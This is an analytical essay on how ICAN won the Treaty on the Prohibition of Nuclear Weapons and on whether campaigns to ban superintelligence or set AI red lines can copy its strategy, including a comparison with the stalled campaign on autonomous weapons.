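# The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) as a model for campaigns on AI risk

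## How ICAN won a treaty banning nuclear weapons

The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) is a coalition of non-governmental organisations based in Geneva. It launched publicly in 2007. Ten years later, 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (the ban treaty), which ICAN had campaigned for, and ICAN received the Nobel Peace Prize. None of the nine nuclear-armed states (the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea) has joined the treaty.

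Some people who want international limits on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) treat ICAN as a model because it began with a few doctors and activists and got a binding treaty over the objections of the most heavily armed governments in the world. Whether another campaign could do the same depends on how ICAN worked and how much it contributed to the result.

### A doctor's email

ICAN grew out of the medical branch of the peace movement. In 2005 governments' five-yearly review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) failed. Under the treaty, five recognised nuclear powers promise to negotiate towards disarmament and the other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Shortly after the review, Ronald McCoy, a Malaysian obstetrician, emailed colleagues in International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW), a federation of doctors' groups that had won the Nobel Peace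 Prize in 1985. McCoy, a former co-president, proposed a grassroots movement for a ban, supplied its name and acronym, and wrote, "Let's start working on this right now" (Malay Mail, 2017).

McCoy's model was the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. That coalition had emphasized the harm mines do to civilians, often years after a war ends, and had also disputed that mines had much military value. Talks in the usual forum, which worked by consensus, produced only weak limits, so Canada and other willing governments wrote a ban outside it. More than 120 states signed the ban in December 1997, but the United States, Russia and China did not.

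Activists in Melbourne took up the proposal, as three of them recount in *ICAN's Origins* (Hawkins, Sweeney and Ruff, 2019). A family foundation paid for a first office in mid-2006, and IPPNW's international council endorsed the campaign unanimously at its Helsinki congress that year. ICAN launched twice, which is why accounts of the launch differ. The first launch was on 23 April 2007 at the Parliament of Victoria in Melbourne, with the former Australian prime minister Malcolm Fraser as patron. The international launch followed on 30 April in Vienna, where NPT members were holding a preparatory meeting.

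ICAN has remained a loose coalition. Its onboarding guide for new campaigners lists over 690 partner organisations in 112 countries. Representatives of some partners sit on a steering group that handles strategy, money and policy. The partners lobby and campaign under their own names, and a staff team coordinates their work. A known weakness of such coalitions, which Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge, is that groups that gladly lend their name may not want to raise funds, employ staff or keep the accounts. IPPNW and its Australian affiliate did this work for ICAN at the start.

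### The chain of steps

The founders' account and the diplomacy that followed show a strategy of six steps, each of which made the next one easier.

1. Describe the weapons by what they do to people. This is the humanitarian approach, and it changes who may speak. In an argument about military balance the nuclear-armed states are the experts. In an argument about burns, radiation and famine, any health ministry has standing.
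2. Give the floor to survivors, doctors and the Red Cross, whom diplomats find hard to dismiss as partisans.
3. Gather the governments that are already willing, without waiting for the rest.
4. Take the question to a forum where a majority can decide. NPT reviews work by consensus, and so does the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body that traditionally negotiates arms treaties, so one nuclear-armed state can block either.
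5. Prohibit the weapons first and leave the machinery of elimination for later.
6. Use the ban to press those who stay outside it, above all allied states (states without nuclear weapons that rely on an ally's for protection), banks and parliaments. The mechanism here is stigmatisation: making the weapons shameful enough that states and firms avoid them even where no law binds them.

ICAN did not have its full strategy in 2007. Its founding principles already included the humanitarian argument, a prominent place for survivors, and a mixture of "horror, humour and hope" to overcome people's habit of looking away. But its stated goal was a treaty process that would both prohibit and eliminate nuclear weapons. According to Hawkins and colleagues, it had settled on a ban as the next feasible step by 2010.

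ICAN's founders concluded from the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions that large military powers could not stop a ban, and that a ban would influence them even if they never joined. The first conclusion is documented, but the second is much harder to establish, and the last step in the chain depends on it.

Survivors' testimony has changed little in form since the campaign began. When the ban treaty's members met in November 2026, Setsuko Thurlow, who was 13 when the bomb fell on Hiroshima, described how her sister and her sister's four-year-old child begged for water until they died. allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026) carried the speech. Such accounts are useful to the campaign largely because they are hard to answer with a theory of deterrence, at least in front of the survivor.

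### Three conferences and a pledge

ICAN's opportunity came at the 2010 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), where member states adopted by consensus a final document that expressed "deep concern at the catastrophic humanitarian consequences of any use of nuclear weapons". At the same meeting, the five recognised nuclear powers rejected calls to start negotiating a nuclear weapons convention, a full disarmament treaty with timetables, inspections and procedures for destroying warheads. They preferred a "step-by-step" approach, in which reductions follow improvements in security.

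Campaigners could use the sentence because it gave governments a mandate to talk about effects on people. They could also use the refusal, which showed that a full convention was not achievable, since nobody can negotiate the dismantling of an arsenal without its owner. A plain prohibition needs no such consent. Its drawback, obvious from the beginning, was that the states agreeing not to have nuclear weapons would be states that already had none.

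Willing governments then built support through a series of joint statements. Switzerland delivered the first in May 2012 on behalf of 16 states. The number of states signing on grew to 80 by April 2013, 125 by that October and 159 by April 2015, more than four-fifths of the United Nations. The statements said it was in the interest of humanity's survival that nuclear weapons never be used again "under any circumstances". Allied states objected to the phrase "under any circumstances" because deterrence rests on a threat to use the weapons in some circumstances, and several of them backed a rival statement that left it out. Japan at first declined to sign the original statement, but signed the next version after protests from the mayor of Nagasaki and campaigning groups.

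Norway, a NATO member, hosted the first conference on the humanitarian impact of nuclear weapons in Oslo in March 2013, and 127 states attended. Scientists presented findings on the effects of a detonation on people, cities and the climate. Relief agencies, including the Red Cross and the UN's development and humanitarian bodies, gave the most damaging testimony. They said that no organisation could give adequate help after a nuclear explosion and that none was likely to build the capacity. ICAN coordinated non-governmental participation in this conference and the two that followed.

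Mexico hosted the second conference, in Nayarit in February 2014, with 146 states attending. The agenda widened to include accidents and miscalculation. In a closing summary, the Mexican chair argued that states had eliminated weapons in the past after outlawing them, called for a diplomatic process towards a binding agreement, and declared Nayarit "a point of no return". The chair did not need other states' agreement to issue the summary, so none of them could veto it.

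Austria used the same freedom in Vienna that December. Representatives of 158 states attended, including the United States and Britain, which had stayed away from Oslo and Nayarit. More than 600 ICAN campaigners gathered in the city beforehand. At the close, Austria issued a pledge in its own name to "fill the legal gap" and to work with others to stigmatise, prohibit and eliminate nuclear weapons. It invited other governments to sign, and 66 had done so before the next NPT review opened in spring 2015. Another 41 signed during the review, which operated by consensus and broke down. Austria renamed the text the Humanitarian Pledge, and by November 127 states had endorsed it.

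It is hard to judge how much credit ICAN deserves. Swiss diplomats coordinated the joint statements, and Austria wrote the pledge. A Norwegian government grant paid for ICAN's international staff in Geneva, and when a new government in Oslo lost interest soon after the first conference, the campaign needed Mexico and Austria to keep the process going. ICAN's founders describe it in this period as the governments' main partner in civil society, which seems about right, though they have an interest in rating their own work highly. Governments convened the conferences and voted, while ICAN brought campaigners and witnesses and kept pressing foreign ministries that might otherwise have let the matter drop.

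### The votes

In 2016 a working group open to all UN members met in Geneva. More than 100 states took part, most of them in favour of prohibition, according to ICAN's *UN resolution to ban nuclear weapons in 2017*. In August the group recommended negotiations on a ban. Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa then put a resolution to the UN General Assembly.

Two votes followed, and people often confuse them. On 27 October 2016 the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved the resolution by 123 votes to 38, with 16 abstentions. Associated Press (2016) reported that the United States, Russia, Britain, France and Israel voted against. North Korea voted in favour but took no part in the talks that followed. *UN Approves Start of Nuclear Ban Talks* (Reif, 2016) described the majority as defying pressure from the major nuclear powers. The full Assembly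 confirmed the decision on 23 December by 113 votes to 35, with 13 abstentions. All three figures were lower because only 161 states voted, down from 177 in October.

The most important clause in the resolution put the negotiations "under the rules of procedure of the General Assembly" (the International Panel on Fissile Materials reproduced the text in *UN First Committee passes resolutions to advance nuclear disarmament and FMCT*, 2016). Those rules let states settle a disputed point by voting, so the nuclear-armed states could not block an agreement by objecting or staying away.

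The nuclear-armed states boycotted the negotiations, as did nearly all of their allies. Elayne Whyte Gómez, a Costa Rican diplomat, presided over two sessions in New York, one lasting a week in March 2017 and the other a little over three weeks in June and July. The conference went through three drafts and adopted the treaty on 7 July by 122 votes to 1, with one abstention. The Netherlands, the only NATO member to take part, voted against, and Singapore abstained.

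Some 70 UN members did not vote, so the result was not as close to unanimous as it looks. The 122 states in favour nearly match the 123 that had backed the resolution in committee nine months earlier. The campaign had turned an existing majority into law, which is a real achievement, but it had not won over the opposition.

### What the treaty forbids, and what it leaves open

Parties to the ban treaty may not develop, test, produce, acquire, possess, stockpile, transfer, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. They also may not let another state station such weapons on their territory, or assist or encourage anyone in any of these activities. Germany, the Netherlands, Belgium, Italy and Turkey, which host American bombs, would have to have them removed if they joined. States cannot attach reservations exempting themselves from particular clauses. A party may withdraw with twelve months'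 notice, but not during an armed conflict. The treaty also requires parties to help people harmed by the use or testing of nuclear weapons and to clean up contaminated land under their control.

A nuclear-armed state can join the treaty in two ways. It can destroy its arsenal before joining and let inspectors confirm that the weapons are gone. Or it can join while still armed, take its weapons out of operation, and agree to a plan with deadlines for destroying them irreversibly. In 2022 the parties set a ten-year limit for destroying the weapons, and gave states that host another country's weapons 90 days to remove them. Either way, the former nuclear power must also accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency that can give credible assurance that it has not diverted or hidden nuclear material.

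The treaty leaves the checking of warheads to a "competent international authority" that it does not name. It also contains no method for counting warheads, observing their dismantling without exposing design secrets, or looking for any that a government has held back. The drafters left these details out on purpose, following the fifth step of the chain. Willing states could finish a short prohibition in about four weeks of talks, and the technical provisions would come when a state with weapons wanted to negotiate them. No such state has come forward. *Nuclear weapons ban faces first test of progress amid rising risks* (Arete News, 2026) noted that governments were still seeking disarmament verification, among other things, when the treaty's first review conference opened in late November 2026.

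### The prize and the pressure campaign

The Norwegian Nobel Committee announced the Peace Prize on 6 October 2017, three months after the vote. It cited ICAN's work to draw attention to the humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons and its "ground-breaking efforts to achieve a treaty-based prohibition". DW's *What is ICAN?* (2017) quotes the committee's chair, Berit Reiss-Andersen, calling ICAN a "driving force" in getting states to promise to stigmatise, prohibit and eliminate the weapons, wording that comes almost directly from Austria's pledge. The prize rewarded a change in argument and in law, and the committee did not credit ICAN with removing any warheads. The treaty was not yet in force. It took effect on 22 January 2021, 90 days after receiving the last of the fifty ratifications it required, in October 2020.

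Since then ICAN has worked mainly on the last step. Its campaign against investment in nuclear weapons producers, *Don't Bank on the Bomb*, began in 2012, before the treaty, but a ban in international law gives campaigners a stronger argument to make to a bank's ethics committee. Cities and members of parliament can sign separate appeals, and over 2,000 parliamentarians have signed theirs. The onboarding guide advises campaigners to get to know the political staff, because they write the speeches, and to bring a poll broken down by party, because legislators care more about their own voters' views than about the substance. It also suggests talking to members from farming districts about what nuclear weapons do to agriculture. People disagree about whether any of this has changed the conduct of a government outside the treaty.

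### Where the treaty stands

The first review conference took place from 30 November to 4 December 2026 at UN headquarters in New York. Its president was Xolisa Mabhongo of South Africa, a country that built nuclear weapons and later dismantled them. The treaty now has 75 parties, and another 26 states have signed without ratifying, for a total of 101 of the 197 states that could join. allAfrica reported that a majority of the world's countries support the treaty, a count that includes those 26 signatories. The treaty fully binds only its parties, which make up fewer than two in five of the states that could join and are well short of the 122 that voted for the text in 2017.

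Forty-six more states attended as observers, bringing the total to almost 150, according to the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting. The parties adopted a declaration and nine decisions by consensus. They dismissed what they called "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence", as Jiji Press (2026) reported in *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*. They also warned about AI in nuclear command and control, the systems states use to monitor, command and launch their weapons. They set up a UN-managed programme to match communities damaged by nuclear tests with offers of money, but put off creating an international trust fund.

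Allied states were divided over whether to attend. Japan declined to come even as an observer. Its foreign minister, Toshimitsu Motegi, announced the decision on 24 November and stressed that a world without nuclear weapons requires the involvement of the states that have them (News On Japan, *Japan Declines to Attend Nuclear Disarmament Conference as Observer*). Australia, which is also under American protection, has observed every meeting since 2022 and this time sent the deputy speaker of its lower house, its most senior representative so far. According to Kawasaki (2026), in *オーストラリアは下院副議長がオブザーバー参加*, a newsletter by one of ICAN's Japanese campaigners, Anthony Albanese led the push in 2018, while in opposition, for the Labor Party to promise to sign and ratify the treaty once in government. Australia has not signed, although Albanese has been prime minister since 2022.

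## The case for copying ICAN in campaigns on AI risk

Japan, Australia and the United States can stay outside the nuclear ban treaty, but they could not prevent it. That part of ICAN's record appeals to people who want to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability at almost every mental task. The companies most likely to build it are American and Chinese. Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). ICAN began without Washington's consent, and a campaign that needs that consent before it can begin may wait a long time.

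### Why a ban without the great powers might matter

A ban binds only the countries that join it, so it has to influence the others through stigma. The usual evidence that this can work comes from landmines. The United States never signed the Mine Ban Treaty, because it wanted to keep mines on the border between North and South Korea. Yet Conn (2017) argued in *Support Grows for UN Nuclear Weapons Ban* that the stigma helped lead it to pledge to give up most of its landmines. It is hard to say how much the stigma contributed, and a government can drop a pledge more easily than it can leave a treaty. Still, a great power moved towards a rule it had refused to accept.

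Stigma could work better on AI than it has on nuclear weapons. Nobody has built superintelligence, so a ban would not require any government to give up something it already relies on. Nuclear-armed states believe their arsenals protect them, whereas advocates of an AI ban argue that no state gains from a machine nobody can control. Private companies also do most AI development, and they need employees, customers and investors, any of whom may object on moral grounds.

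Employees at AI companies have already opposed some uses of their technology. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from a $200 million contract with the US Department of War. More than a thousand Google and OpenAI employees then urged their own firms to hold to the same limits, according to the website of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign for an international agreement. No treaty required any of them to do this. But surveillance and killing were disreputable long before AI, and it is less clear that engineers would come to see building a more capable model, which is their job, as disreputable too.

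*A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is more hopeful. It argues that popular culture has already taught people to fear AI, so campaigners need only connect that fear to present troubles such as unemployment rather than create a stigma from nothing. The ban treaty does not directly test this prediction.

### The Future of Life Institute

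The best-documented link between ICAN and AI campaigning is the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit founded in 2014 that works on AI, nuclear weapons and other large-scale dangers. Shortly before the ban negotiations opened in 2017, FLI interviewed two of ICAN's leading figures on its podcast: Beatrice Fihn, then ICAN's executive director, and Susi Snyder, the principal author of *Don't Bank on the Bomb*.

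On 27 March 2017, the first day of the talks, FLI gave the conference's president an open letter from more than 3,400 scientists. The letter, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *UN Ban on Nuclear Weapons Open Letter* (2018), supports a ban on nuclear weapons that would "stigmatize them like biological and chemical weapons". Future of Life Institute's *FLI March, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) said that no supporter of the talks was naive enough to think a treaty would "magically rid the world of nuclear weapons", and that the goal was to stigmatise them as landmines had been. FLI also hosted a side event at the UN on financial stigmatisation, the tactic behind *Don't Bank on the Bomb*.

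Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who is president of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), told Conn that stigma would work gradually, first pressing countries to cut their arsenals to the minimum they needed for deterrence. After ICAN won the Nobel Peace Prize, he called collaborating with it "an honor and a pleasure" in FLI's *ICAN Wins Nobel Peace Prize*. FLI therefore knew ICAN's method at first hand, and had endorsed the part that is hardest to prove, that stigma leads countries to reduce their arsenals.

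Eight years later, FLI published the Statement on Superintelligence, which Semafor covered in *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (22 October 2025). The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed "safely and controllably". More than 800 prominent people signed it in 2025, and FLI's public count later reached 134,015. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists signatories from Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, to Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Beatrice Fihn also signed.

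Fihn's signature is the clearest personal connection between the two campaigns. It shows that she supports the demand, but FLI may not have modelled the statement on ICAN, and FLI's announcement does not cite ICAN as a precedent.

The demands also differ. ICAN considers nuclear weapons unacceptable in anyone's hands, whereas the statement leaves room for superintelligence once it is safe and the public agrees. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and a signatory, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". The conditions probably made it easier to get both Bannon and Rice to sign. They may also make superintelligence harder to stigmatize, since it is difficult to shame a company for pursuing something that campaigners might later welcome.

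FLI released a poll of Americans alongside the statement. It found that 5% supported the existing, unregulated development of AI, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 64% said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. Tegmark summarised this as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", which overstates the first result because not everyone who rejects unregulated development wants a prohibition. The 64% is a better measure of support for the statement's proposal. It is still a large majority, although FLI had a stake in the result.

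### Red lines by the end of 2026

The Global Call for AI Red Lines cites the ban treaty. Red lines are uses or behaviours of AI that an international agreement would forbid. Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the call at the UN on 22 September 2025. The French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society, and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI organised it. The launch announcement, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), reported support from more than 200 prominent individuals and 70 organisations. Those numbers have since passed 300 and 90.

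The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asks governments to agree on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. Its website gives examples, including bans on AI that copies itself without authorisation and on weapons that kill without meaningful human control, but leaves the choice of red lines to scientists and diplomats. The call cites the landmine and nuclear bans as evidence that "determined coalitions of middle powers and civil society can produce binding instruments" when the largest military powers refuse to join. This applies ICAN's central claim to AI. The same passage also cites the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and several other agreements that the great powers did join, so the organisers have not committed to ICAN's approach of seeking a treaty without them.

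The red-lines campaign has chosen a harder route than ICAN in one respect. It says that any treaty needs auditable verification and an independent body to oversee it, while ICAN's allies banned nuclear weapons first and left verification for later. No state has signed the red-lines call either, although former presidents and ministers have. The nuclear process sped up after 16 states made a joint statement in May 2012.

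With less than four weeks of 2026 left, there is no agreement. The organisers had planned for something more modest than their headline demand. By the end of the year, they envisaged, either a General Assembly resolution would invite negotiations or a group of willing states would launch them. The progress they report is mainly six workshops in five countries and contact with diplomats from more than twenty.

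Calls for red lines on AI have advanced further than the diplomacy needed to set them. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in September that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, had made such a call in a speech to the Human Rights Council. On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, closed an AI safety summit in Barbados by asking states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) describes a plan for shared evaluation, independent oversight and openness about accidents. Even if states meet that timetable, the framework will not be ready until late 2027, and Guterres did not ask them to prohibit anything in particular.

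### ControlAI, PauseAI and a British ban

Other campaigns make demands that resemble ICAN's without claiming the connection. ControlAI, a non-profit, wants governments to stop anyone, anywhere, from creating superintelligence. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, its founder, Miotti (2026), proposes that the United States prohibit it at home and then seek an international agreement. His model there is nuclear non-proliferation. Miotti reports that more than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers have warned of the danger and called for binding limits. The notes to the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *The Case for a Global Ban on Superintelligence (with Andrea Miotti)* (2026) list tobacco regulation as the comparison.

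PauseAI, a volunteer movement, wants a worldwide halt to the development of the most advanced AI until people know how to do it safely and under democratic control. Its *Theory of Change* says that a small group of countries often initiates a treaty and others then join, which could also describe the nuclear ban. But the document's examples are the bans on blinding laser weapons and on CFCs, the gases that damaged the ozone layer, so it shows only a resemblance to ICAN. The examples also don't show that a treaty can succeed if the great powers refuse to join, because the United States, Russia and China joined both agreements.

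Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, has made the proposal closest to ICAN's sequence, though he does not mention ICAN. In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a commentary for the London defence institute RUSI, he argues that Britain should ban the development of superintelligence at home and then build a coalition of states to ban it globally. He thinks Britain is well placed to lead because it hosted the first AI safety summit in 2023 and set up the first government institute for testing advanced AI. Browne signed FLI's statement and appears among ControlAI's supporters.

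In one way, a British ban would start from a stronger position than the nuclear ban. Norway, Mexico and Austria had no nuclear weapons to give up, but Britain is home to Google DeepMind, one of the leading AI laboratories, so its law would bind a real developer from the first day. That also makes the ban much harder for a government to accept. Browne is asking Britain to take the role that Austria had in the nuclear ban, whose negotiations Britain boycotted.

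### ICAN's steps applied to superintelligence

Setting ICAN's chain of steps beside a ban on superintelligence shows how much of the work AI campaigners have done.

| Step | What ICAN had | Counterpart for superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the harm to people | Burns, radiation, famine | Loss of control and extinction, which are forecasts |
| Find witnesses | Survivors, doctors, the Red Cross | AI scientists and former laboratory staff; no counterpart yet to survivors |
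| Gather willing governments | Norway, Mexico and Austria as hosts | No counterpart yet |
| Move to a forum that votes | UN General Assembly rules | The same forum is open, but has given no mandate for a ban |
| Write the prohibition first | A short treaty, with verification left for later | A detailed unofficial draft, with verification included |
| Press those outside | Lawmakers, cities and banks | Over 150 lawmakers in two countries; no counterpart yet to *Don't Bank on the Bomb* |

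Campaigns on AI risk will find it hard to recruit witnesses who have experienced the harm they warn about. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI, can explain why they are afraid, and ControlAI's supporters include Steven Adler, who led OpenAI's evaluations of dangerous capabilities. But they are experts making predictions, and other experts can disagree with them. The red-lines announcement cites cases of delusion and suicide linked to AI as early signs of worse to come. Bereaved families could speak to diplomats, but their testimony would concern existing chatbots, which a ban on superintelligence would leave on the market.

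Barbados has come closest to acting as a host government. Its prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that participants in the November summit had urged support for an initiative to keep the most advanced models under human control. But the summit's formal call to action was for more investment in AI capacity in the Global South. Norway's 2013 conference dealt only with what a nuclear explosion does to people, and no government has yet led a meeting on AI with such a narrow focus.

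Advocates have already written treaty text, on a different pattern from ICAN's. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, includes numerical thresholds that its drafters call guesses. They compare the draft with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which each country settled the details of inspection separately. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a treaty proposal, also draws on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as well as the conventions on biological and chemical weapons and the agreement on CFCs. The speaker warns against taking much comfort from these precedents, which show only that governments have done somewhat similar things before.

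Pressure on investors looks like the easiest gap to close. AI companies raise money from funds and banks that have reputations to protect, and FLI was already promoting financial stigmatisation in 2017. But campaigners have no treaty, or even a widely accepted definition, that a bank could use to decide which investments to avoid. *Don't Bank on the Bomb* began five years before the ban treaty, but it was already clear what counted as a nuclear weapon.

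### The trial so far: killer robots

The AI campaign Stop Killer Robots has followed this tradition for more than a decade. The coalition wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human decision. Russell (2022) recalls a "puzzling email" from Human Rights Watch in February 2013 asking for support for the new campaign. Russell founded the Berkeley centre that later helped organise the red-lines call, so the campaign and the call involve some of the same people.

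The campaign has tried "in ways large and small" to emulate the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, according to Lawfare, an American legal publication. ICAN's founders also took the landmines campaign as their model. ICAN has also supported the campaign. Its executive director, Melissa Parke, agreed with Guterres that a binding treaty on autonomous weapons was crucial (Parke (2023)).

Stop Killer Robots copied the coalition, the humanitarian message and the courting of friendly governments, but it has not got those governments to negotiate in a forum that votes. Talks have taken place since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in Geneva, which works by consensus, so one country can hold them up. In March 2022 Russia used up two days of a five-day meeting by refusing to accept the agenda. The campaign saw the danger of deadlock early, and its kit for campaigners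 (Stop Killer Robots, 2020) pointed out that earlier deadlocks in the same forum had led to treaties on landmines and cluster munitions outside it.

Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) made the full case for leaving the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. It compared the processes that produced the landmine, cluster munition and nuclear bans and found that each had a common purpose, decisions by vote, firm deadlines and wide participation, all of which the Geneva talks lacked. Human Rights Watch (2023) then argued that like-minded states could complete a treaty on autonomous weapons in 15 months or less. The main reason to stay is that the Geneva talks include the major military powers, and a treaty written elsewhere would probably leave their weapons untouched. ICAN accepted that trade-off, but the governments that favour rules on autonomous weapons have so far declined to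 do so.

Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons came to the review conference of November 2026 with more support than ever. Experts had agreed a text in September, which Human Rights Watch judged a sufficient basis for negotiations in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Later that month, the Future of Life Institute co-sponsored a forum in New York with the Red Cross, the UN human rights office and six governments (*Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons*, 2026). Four of those governments (Austria, Brazil, Mexico and Nigeria) had also sponsored the 2016 resolution that opened the nuclear ban talks. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots published its tally, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

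It made little difference. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal proceedings all week and the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Austria, Brazil and others softened their positions in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing. At 4:30 on the morning of 21 November, negotiators announced a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years. *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) quotes Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, who said that Russia had insisted on removing the words "prohibitions and restrictions". The previous review conference, in 2021, had asked experts to elaborate "possible measures", also by consensus, so the wording had changed only a little in five years. Rauf thinks the committed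 states are increasingly willing to go elsewhere if the talks up to 2028 also fail.

Someone who wants AI campaigners to copy ICAN can fairly say that the campaign against autonomous weapons never fully tested the model, because the states stayed in a forum where one objection could stop them. In *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, Rosert and Sauer (2020) instead fault the campaign's strategy. They compared autonomous weapons with landmines and blinding lasers and concluded that the campaign had borrowed its strategy from earlier successes without adapting it to autonomous weapons. Landmine campaigners could say that a mine cannot tell a child from a soldier. In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, Rosert and Sauer point out that the same objection to autonomous weapons would no longer apply once the weapons could tell the difference. They would base the case on human dignity, an objection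 that would still apply however good the sensors became.

The deadlock in Geneva does not prove them right, since Russia could have used its veto just as easily against a campaign with a better message. But their warning applies to AI more widely. According to *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, a summary from IFSH, the Hamburg peace research institute where Rosert works, they also doubt that states can ban autonomous weapons as a category, and would instead require human control over the critical steps in choosing and attacking a target. The list of forbidden AI behaviours that the red-lines campaign wants is close to that approach. A ban on superintelligence, by contrast, would ban a category, and it would depend on scientists continuing to say that the technology is unsafe.

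## The case against copying ICAN

In the nine years since ICAN won its treaty, no nuclear-armed state has joined it or disarmed. Critics conclude that the campaign achieved little beyond the treaty vote, and that AI campaigners who copy it should expect the same. Even people who rate ICAN's record more highly may doubt that its method suits AI, which companies are developing quickly and already sell to the public.

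### Two theories of disarmament

*On Theories of Change* (Williams 2026) contains the most detailed criticism of the treaty. Heather Williams directs the nuclear programme at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and took part in the three humanitarian conferences of 2013 and 2014. Supporters of the treaty have written most of its history, so she interviewed officials who dealt with it in the Obama and first Trump administrations. Those officials have their own record to defend, and the study's publisher, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, designs American nuclear weapons. But the interviews explain why the US government was never tempted to join.

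Williams compares two theories of how disarmament happens. In one, the step-by-step approach, states negotiate verified cuts once they feel less threatened. Williams credits this approach with eliminating nearly 90% of the world's nuclear weapons. She admits that it offers no route from a small arsenal to none, and that it stalls when a great power invades its neighbour.

In ICAN's theory, stigma spreads through the public, voters push their governments to act, and the resulting law eventually puts pressure even on states that never signed it. Williams doubts that law drives disarmament at all. She notes that Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland withdrew from the Mine Ban Treaty in 2025 because they wanted mines to defend themselves, which makes the landmine ban a weaker precedent.

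She also objects that the treaty puts pressure only on democracies. ICAN has 86 partner organisations in the United States, 57 in France and 31 in Britain, but two in China and one in Russia. She argues that if the campaign succeeded, it would disarm the West and leave authoritarian states with their arsenals. Alexander Kmentt, an Austrian diplomat who helped lead the treaty process, replies that democracies debate such questions openly and that change usually begins there. That explains why the pressure is uneven, but not what would happen if it worked. An AI campaign would face the same objection, since the lawmakers who back ControlAI are British and Canadian and none are Chinese.

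Williams rejects the common claim that the United States boycotted the negotiations. Every official she asked denied it, and she argues that the treaty's supporters deliberately excluded the nuclear-armed states by refusing to compromise with them. "Excluded" seems too strong for talks that any UN member could attend, although the nuclear-armed states would have lost the votes. Her interviews also show that American officials worried about the treaty's effect on US alliances. In October 2016 the United States urged NATO members to vote against opening negotiations, and State Department officials measured success by whether allies stayed out. So American diplomats thought the treaty might influence allied states. This is some evidence for ICAN's theory, though it shows only what the diplomats feared.

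Williams judges the results against targets that ICAN's staff had set: treaty members would carry out their duties, outsiders would begin to follow the norm, and membership would spread. Only about half the members had submitted the required reports. Kazakhstan, a member, hosts a test site where Russia launched a nuclear-capable missile in 2023. The Kazakh government says this is allowed because the test involved no nuclear explosive. Sweden, an early supporter of the humanitarian conferences, decided in 2019 that joining the treaty would rule out NATO membership, and it joined NATO in 2024. Switzerland's government has refused to sign despite instructions from its parliament.

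She concludes that supporters carried out their theory fairly successfully, but that it has produced neither a norm against possessing nuclear weapons nor any reductions in their number. She advises them to work with nuclear-armed states on reducing the risk of war and strengthening the NPT. Her conclusion may be premature, since ICAN's staff expected nuclear-armed states to start adjusting their policies within about a decade, and the ban treaty has been in force for less than six years.

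### Has the treaty changed governments?

Spending on nuclear weapons is rising fast. ICAN's *2025 Nuclear Weapons Spending Reaches $119 billion* puts the nine states' total at $118.8 billion in 2025, up 19% in a year. *Nuclear weapons spending surges to record high of $119bn, report says* (Power, 2026) gives the increase as $16.8 billion, which is closer to 16%. The United States accounted for three quarters of the increase. A rise of either size rules out any claim that the treaty has brought total spending down. The treaty may still have had some effect, because nobody knows what governments would have spent without it, and the United States had planned to modernise its arsenal long before 2025.

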